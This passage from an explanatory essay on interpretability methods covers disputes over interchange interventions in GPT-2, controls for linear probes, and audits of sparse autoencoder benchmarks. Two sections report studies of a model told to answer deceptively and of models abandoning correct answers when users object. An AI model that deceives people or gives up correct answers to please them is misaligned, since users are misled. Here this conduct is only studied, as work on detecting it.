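Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal in that network, so patching along (0, 0, 1) should count as sound. But this direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is an 80% loss of effect. That loss would make the sound direction an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues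 used.

The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, a loss of only 60%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. These figures assume that the remaining part keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss for both directions, returning the output to 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss even larger. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling.

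Wu and colleagues argue that a faithful direction will often include a disconnected part, because a network's ordinary activations occupy only part of the available space, and that part need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the illusory and sound directions is artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of the sound one. They reply that in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

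The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result is an effect at all. Wu and colleagues regard it as a null result because the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. A fall in the logit difference can also be trivial. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that reducing the logit difference by nearly half is a large effect for one component, because several components usually carry the same signal and three such reductions together would reliably change the answer.

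The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP has hardly any information about the order of the names. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined the original paper as a co-author for its published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). This version adds that the effect appears to be strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

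The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation should cover. The patch along the MLP direction shows that GPT-2 can be made to use a pathway through the MLP, and Wu and colleagues consider such hidden causal structure worth finding. But someone who wants to know how GPT-2 picks a name on ordinary prompts needs evidence that the pathway is active on those prompts. Copying the whole MLP activation increased the logit difference by 8%, which is evidence that the pathway is not active on them.

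### Working rules

The researcher should fix the type of map and the size of each block before seeing any test results. A rotation is a reasonable starting point. If it fails, a more flexible map may be justified, but only if that map does much worse on the controls than on the network under study.

The most useful control is an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. The researcher trains the same type of map on both networks, with the same data, and compares the scores. In the experiment with matching vectors, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 80% would have been weak evidence of a learned algorithm, because the untrained network could reach it too. A second control is to test an algorithm that the network is unlikely to follow. If a map fits that algorithm equally well, the map is too flexible.

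The test interventions should differ from the training interventions in whatever the map might have memorised. In the main Pythia experiment, the two sets shared no sentences but used the same names, and the untrained models still passed. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, even their flexible maps could not align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model kept a perfect score with a flexible map and a reasonably high one with a linear map.

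Wu and colleagues criticise another experiment by Makelov and colleagues for the same reason. In that experiment, DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the test used the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to produce one particular answer. It would have to work for landmarks outside the training set before we could conclude that it carries a landmark's location in general.

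However, new test inputs don't rule out dormant pathways, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 shows. The researcher should also keep patched activations close to those that arise in ordinary runs. One way is to choose pairs of inputs so that a correct patch produces a state that some real input would also produce. In the addition example, if the network holds $a+b=7$ and $c=4$ after the patch, the input (3, 4, 4) could have produced that state.

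Researchers can also compare what the patched component passes to later layers before and after the patch. In GPT-2, the MLP's contribution to the signal that the later heads read depended only weakly on the order of the names before the patch. Afterwards it depended on the order strongly, and in the opposite direction. A change like this suggests that the patch has created a signal instead of copying one. Ablation can cause a related problem in circuits because it changes the inputs to the remaining components.

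The researcher can also copy the whole component and check whether the effect remains. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at places the computation cannot bypass, such as the residual stream at a given token position, and separately checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

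## Judging a probe

A linear probe could compute the sum of insertion sort's stored list [2, 4, 5] by giving each number a weight of 1. It would be right every time, although the program never uses the sum. Probe accuracy measures how well information can be decoded from a system, and the system's later steps may never use that information. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from those examples rather than from anything the network computed.

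### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word from its activations and memorising the label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

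On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. With only 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 80.6% on random ones.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

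Random labels also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but the control task allows it only one label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt for the language model itself as the probe, and it scored 74.5% on the control task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A prompted model can use its own layers to learn random labels, so the control score no longer measures only what the probe can learn.

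A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

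If a model answers easy questions about older events correctly and fails on events after its training data ended, a probe for correctness may only detect that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by adding obscure older facts that the model gets wrong. It also trains a classifier on features of the prompt, such as year, topic and length, and counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it beats this classifier.

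### Amnesic probing

Control tasks don't test whether the network uses what a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information and measuring how much performance dropped. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

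Removing any directions might hurt the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
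| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

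The part-of-speech result is good evidence of use because random deletion did little damage. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence, because it required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues ran a second control that gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For part of speech, this restored the original accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed other information.

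The null result for phrases has limits too. In this test, the input included the words BERT was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a slightly larger drop than random deletion caused. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and then just carry the information forward.

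### How a more accurate probe can be less faithful

The way a researcher fits a probe can create a gap between what the probe can decode and what the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression minimises that error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights.

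Their derivation describes the activations by principal components, which are directions along which the activations are uncorrelated across the dataset. The problem then splits into a separate one for each direction. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one direction and $f_j$ the number to predict, both shifted to average zero over the $n$ examples. The weight $w$ on that direction minimises

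$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\sigma_z^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction. Least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.

Even a direction unrelated to $f$ will have a small covariance with it in a finite sample, typically about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$. Least squares divides this by $\sigma_z^2$, so the weight is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt{n})$. The less the activations vary along the direction, the larger this weight becomes. Ridge regression prevents this because its divisor can't fall below $\lambda/n$.

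Suppose there are 10,000 examples and $f$ has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a direction that has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with $f$. It ignores another direction that has a standard deviation of 0.001 and a covariance with $f$ of about 0.00001 by chance.

| Direction | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight ($\lambda = 100$) |
|---|---|---|
| Used, variance 4 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
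| Ignored, variance 0.000001 | 10 | 0.001 |

The ignored direction hardly affects the least-squares predictions, since its weight of 10 times a typical value of 0.001 is 0.01. But that direction accounts for over 99.9% of the squared weight, so the probe points almost entirely along it. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 moves the activations by 0.1 along the ignored direction and by 0.0025 along the one the network uses, so the network's output would barely change.

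Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep track of the probability of each state. Both these probabilities and the correct prediction for any set of them can be calculated exactly. They edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different set of probabilities, then compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that set.

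The second network was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The researchers copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the first person's. For comparison, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction from the effects of interventions. In the table, probe loss is the error in predicting the quantity from the activations, and intervention loss is the error in the network's output after the edit.

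| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 0° |

On the hidden Markov model, the least-squares probe's probe loss was about one-fortieth of the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was 110 times as high. On Llama, the least-squares probe's intervention loss was 13.7, the same as when the activations were left unchanged. The ridge probe's was roughly half that, though the predicted decade was still typically off by about 2.7 decades.

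Directions could matter in combination even if each one has no effect by itself. The researchers therefore used DAS to search among the 100 principal components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama, and it found no combination that affected the output. The direction found by ridge regression in Llama had a variance of 3.83 and only a small component along a direction with a variance of 25,570, so ridge regression wasn't simply picking out the directions with the most variance.

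Nearly all these figures come from probes fitted and evaluated on the same data. This matters most for Llama. When the researchers held back a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The ridge probe was therefore more accurate on new names, and anyone choosing by held-out loss would have picked it. On the hidden Markov model, they would have picked the wrong probe, because least squares had a held-out loss of 0.00043, against 0.0049 for ridge, but had no effect on the output.

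The researchers also chose each ridge penalty for its low intervention loss, which favors ridge regression in that column. The mathematics explains why least squares can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression will find the direction a network uses. The source of the small covariances is still unexplained. For the hidden Markov model, it can't be sampling noise, because the main dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

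The theory covers probes that predict numbers, but most probes are classifiers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar instability in a classifier that separates true from false statements. The classifier's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty tested. But as the penalty increased, only 23, then 18, then 4 of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised version stayed in the top 30.

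### Decodable but inert, causal but hard to decode

Low probe accuracy can also mislead. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that had been trained to count up to ten black shapes and did so with 100% accuracy. The network divides an image into patches and has one token for each, plus a "CLS" token that it uses for its final answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token, and separately copied tokens between images with different counts.

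| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Middle | Low, but rising | Changes the answer |
| Patch with an object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | High | Changes the answer |

In one test, researchers copied the middle-layer token for a square from an image with two objects into an image that contained only that square. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although the copied token represented an object that was already there. The token must have carried some information about the rest of the original image, but the probe could barely detect it. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the same kind of token, but the network no longer used that information.

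Huang and Chang report the same pattern for 20 pairs of images, all in one network. The middle-layer information was also incomplete. With three objects, copying one object's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A linear probe may also score low because the network stores the count in a form the probe can't decode.

Probe accuracy does not help locate a computation if the probe is highly accurate at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, but the paper's intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

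### Taking a truth probe apart

When removing a probe's direction changes a model's answers, the parts responsible for the change may not be those that align best with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues used a published method to find a "truth direction" in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one of Google's open models. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to split its activations into parts.

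Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. They then removed sets of 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highly ranked for both alignment and effect on the model's output | 12.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output on real inputs | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

A feature can align closely with the probe but almost never be active, so it contributes little to the output of either the probe or the model. The second set ranked features by alignment and by the gradient of the model's answer, which estimates how much a small change in each feature would affect that answer. The third set accounted for how active each feature was, and worked much better than alignment alone. So the probe helped find the features that mattered, but its weights alone weren't enough to identify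 them.

In a sample of 800 statements, removing the second set changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips don't mean the model became honest. The study also covers one layer of one model, and the autoencoder's copy of the activations was imperfect.

A statistically significant probe result also needs to be tested with an intervention. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will give up a correct answer when a user objects. They scored each direction by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case where the model gives up its answer above one where it doesn't (0.5 is chance). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUC of 0.632, above the 0.580 threshold they had derived from shuffled labels,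 but removing it had no clear effect. Removing a direction with an AUC of 0.710 from Llama-3.1-8B also had no clear effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUC was 0.778, removing the direction reduced the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 17.8% to 13.0%.

Three models are too few to show that a direction with a higher AUC is more likely to matter, and the hidden Markov model is a clear counterexample for least-squares probes. Aamir and Bin Adil used the difference between average activations. This method doesn't divide by variance, so it can't inflate low-variance directions in the same way.

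### Probes that beat the model's own answers

A probe trained on correct answers is sometimes more accurate than the model whose activations it uses. Like any proxy that is more accurate than the original, it can't fully explain the model's answers. The probe may be using information that is in the activations but isn't reflected in the model's answers, or its higher accuracy may come from its own training.

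Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three language models on about 1,700 factual questions each. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored the answers with a linear probe and compared it with two other scores, the probability the model gave to each answer and the probability that it called the answer correct when asked. For each scoring method, they paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

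The question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, had two correct answers and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its own judgement of correctness ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

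Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to keep the probe from supplying the knowledge itself. They removed training questions that also appeared in the test, and made sure that no married couple appeared in both sets with the names reversed. They trained the probe mainly on questions the model could already answer, pairing the correct answer with a wrong one the model had generated. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise whether the model knew the topic instead of which answer was right.

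The probe still had an advantage over the output scores, because only the probe learned from labelled answers. A fairer comparison would train a second small classifier on the same labels, using only the output scores and visible features of the answer, such as its length. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write out conclusions. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, and for one 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUC 0.947 against 0.818).

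They also gave models a logic task with one-word answers, YES or NO. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50%, yet a probe could tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. Most of this information was already in the model's output. The logit for YES was always higher than the logit for NO, so the model always answered YES, but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Requiring a larger gap for a YES answer raised accuracy to 81% without any access to the activations.

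| Model | Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | AUC of the logit gap | AUC of the probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

Only the difference between the two AUC columns is evidence of information that the output doesn't express, and that difference is small for the larger models. Some of the probe's success also came from the wording of the conclusions. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B still had an AUC of 0.817 without the premises needed to judge them.

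However, a badly placed threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Their gap corresponds to the difference between the logit gap and the probe in the table, and it may be larger because recalling obscure facts is a different task from checking logic.

Another control is to train the same probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. For most models and tasks, another model's activations worked about as well as its own, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions where exactly one of the two models was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics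 they had none. A probe that works equally well on another model's activations is probably detecting how hard the question is.

Even if a probe really does outperform the model's output, that shows only that the information can be decoded. If the model never expresses the information, its later steps may not use it.

### What to check first

The cheapest checks should come first, because a probe that fails them may not be worth an intervention experiment.

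1. **Find out what the labels describe.** A probe for the correct answer and a probe for the model's answer have different purposes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one of each on the same activations, which makes it possible to see where they differ.
2. **Test on a different kind of data.** Hold back whole datasets or topics, not just random examples.
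3. **Try to match the score without the model's activations.** Use features of the text, another model's activations, and labels shuffled within groups that share an obvious shortcut.
4. **If the probe beats the model, look at the logits.** Fit a threshold to the output scores before concluding that the model hides what it knows.
5. **Refit the probe with several penalties.** If its direction changes greatly while its accuracy stays the same, accuracy can't identify the direction the model uses.
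6. **Intervene on new inputs.** Predict how the output should change, then compare the result with random directions and with a direction already known to work. A change in the predicted direction is evidence of use, provided the edit hasn't activated a dormant pathway. If nothing changes, the model may still use the information in another layer or keep a second copy elsewhere.

The first three checks are enough to claim that the information is present. Claiming that it is present but that the model doesn't express it also requires the fourth. Claiming that the model uses the information requires the last two as well.

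## Judging a sparse autoencoder

Suppose a network stores two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second feature appears only together with a stronger first one. The activation vector (3, 1) then contains 3 units of the first feature and 1 of the second. A sparse autoencoder could instead learn the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) and describe the same vector as 2 units of its first direction and 1.41 of its second. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the wrong one gets a lower score on the usual sparsity penalty, which adds up the units (3.41 against 4). An accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the network's features.

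The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list $z$, and a decoder, which turns the list into the copy $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this latent adds to the copy. The columns together form the dictionary.

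Standard training adds the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ to the copying error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ to keep most latents inactive. Some newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

### What the usual scores are meant to show

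The most common score is *explained variance*, which compares the copying error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathbb{E}[h]\|^2}.$$

A perfect copy scores 1. Researchers usually report several other scores as well.

| Score | Procedure | What a high score should show |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Compare the copy with the activation | The dictionary accounts for most of the variation in the activations |
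| Loss after substitution | Run the model on the copy | The copy keeps what later layers need to predict text |
| Automated interpretability | One language model describes when a latent is active, and another predicts its activity from the description | The latent responds to something a person can name |
| Sparse probing | Predict a concept, such as sentiment, from the latent that best separates examples with and without it | A single latent stands for the concept |
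| Causal editing | Copy latents from one input to another to change one fact and leave the others alone | Different latents control different facts |

In causal editing, one of the five procedures, researchers try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French. None of the five compares the dictionary with the features the network uses, because nobody has a list of those features.

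### A test with known features

Researchers can know the true features if they make the activations themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. It gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match how the data was built. It counted a feature as recovered if some column of the decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction).

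In the easier setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In the harder setting, some features appeared in about 6% of activations and others in only a few per million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. Explained variance was about 0.71, and three of the four architectures recovered 7% to 9% of the features. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

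TopK was the exception. It recovered 99.9% of the features in the easier setting, so the failure isn't common to all sparse autoencoders. In the harder setting, where the features' frequencies varied, it recovered only 43%.

A sparse autoencoder can copy its input well without finding the right features because its dictionary is so large. There are more than $10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 directions out of 3,200, and many of these combinations come close to any given vector in 100 dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives the difference between the loss that training minimises and the error in recovering the true features. This difference disappears when the features are extremely sparse, but not in general.

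Explained variance may still help to compare dictionaries. The same four architectures were also tried on a more realistic synthetic benchmark, in which features are correlated. With 20 active latents, the scores were:

| Architecture | Explained variance | Average similarity of true features to their closest match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
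| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The two columns rank the four architectures in the same order, but an explained variance of 0.80 went with a poor match to the true features. This suggests that explained variance is more useful for ranking dictionaries on the same data than for deciding whether any of them has recovered the true features, though four architectures are too few to establish a rule.

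### Partly random dictionaries

For real language models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained dictionaries with three controls in which part of the autoencoder stays random:

- The *Frozen Decoder* has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the rest, including when each latent is active.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
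- The *Frozen Encoder* has random encoder weights, so training can adjust a latent's threshold and its direction in the decoder but not the pattern it responds to.

The headline comparison takes the best control for each score. It gives 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for trained dictionaries on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The separate results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

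| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single control came close to the trained dictionary on every score. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, the trained dictionaries were better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so it is fairer to call the controls almost as good than equal.

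The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which did best overall, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could have turned many of the directions much of the way towards real features. But a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with such a direction, lowered the sparse probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

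The causal editing test provides little evidence about the controls, because even the trained dictionaries barely do better than no edit. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained dictionaries scored 0.51 and the controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries scored 0.53.

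If a dictionary with random directions can score 0.69 on sparse probing, a score of 0.72 is only weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are right. The test also can't show that trained dictionaries contain no real features, because it hardly separates good dictionaries from bad ones. The February 2026 version of the paper concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The version accepted at the ICML conference concludes only that current scores are insufficient to certify meaningful features, which is the strongest conclusion the evidence supports. The researchers did not test transcoders, which model a layer's computation instead of copying one vector, and do not assume that transcoders would show the same gaps.

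### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) in some copies and randomised them in others.

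They then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. A judge saw passages with certain tokens marked and decided whether the marks matched the description. The judge did about as well for many of the random models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. It did little better than chance in a control where the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared.

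A random network may score well because it still receives the same vector whenever the word "bank" appears, so its activations carry consistent information about the current word. A latent that is active only on "bank" is easy to describe and scores well, although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models were mostly active on one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

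Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that dictionaries for trained models capture more than those for random ones. They mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A random-model control can therefore reveal learned features if the score is sensitive to them. The control doesn't work for loss after substitution, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the substitution.

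### The audit of SAEBench

Most of these scores are part of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations in three ways:

- **Noise.** Chanin scored one published dictionary five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to come from the test.
- **Known features.** Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether those that recovered the features better also scored higher. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, served as a reference.
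- **Training.** Chanin scored dictionaries repeatedly as they trained. A good score should rise during training, and it should differ between dictionaries by more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next.

The remaining two of the six evaluations are *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) and *spurious correlation removal* (SCR). TPP removes the latents tied to one class, such as a profession, and measures whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears after the latents tied to gender are removed.

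| Evaluation | Variation between repeats | Main result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.2% | Separated very different dictionaries well | Most reliable, but weak on similar dictionaries |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.3–1.2% | Rose with recovery of known features | Reasonable, but good dictionaries all score near the maximum |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Did not separate similar dictionaries | Repeatable, but untested on known features |
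| Causal editing | 0.2% | Separated similar dictionaries slightly | Repeatable, but untested on known features |
| TPP | 3–39% | Fell during training | Avoid |
| SCR | 3–6% | Ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones | Avoid |

Sparse probing scores correlated with feature recovery at 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents the probe could use. For features that the dictionary was too small to include, the correlation was between −0.41 and 0.23, so the relationship was largely specific to features the dictionary could include. TPP had no correlation with recovery at its default setting. When SCR removed 500 latents, its correlation was −0.64, meaning that dictionaries that recovered features better tended to score lower.

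For sparse probing with one latent, Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the frozen controls, the headline gap between trained and partly random dictionaries was 0.03. The controls used three seeds, which reduces the noise, but gaps of this size are still close to the limit of what the test can detect.

Copying error distinguished the dictionaries more clearly than any other measure in the audit, but the synthetic tests show that a dictionary can have a fairly low copying error and still have the wrong features. The audit is also limited because its training tests used a single language model and two of its evaluations need real text, so nobody could check those two against known features.

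### What a small rise in loss can hide

Loss after substitution measures the copy's effect on the model, so it seems a more direct test, but the recovered share can be high even when the model gets much worse. In the earlier example, replacing the activations raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, and the recovered share was 0.9. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a rise of 0.5 means that this probability is typically about 40% lower. The recovered share is still high because its zero point is the loss of a model with ablated activations, which performs extremely badly.

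Loss also ignores what happens to the wrong answers. Suppose the original model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 and two wrong words 0.4 and 0.1. If the copy swaps the probabilities of the two wrong words, the loss stays exactly the same. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* registers the change, because it compares the whole distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i} = 0.4\log 4 - 0.1\log 4 \approx 0.42.$$

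SAEBench includes a score based on this divergence, but the score also uses the ablated model as its zero point, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains. The raw divergence is easier to interpret.

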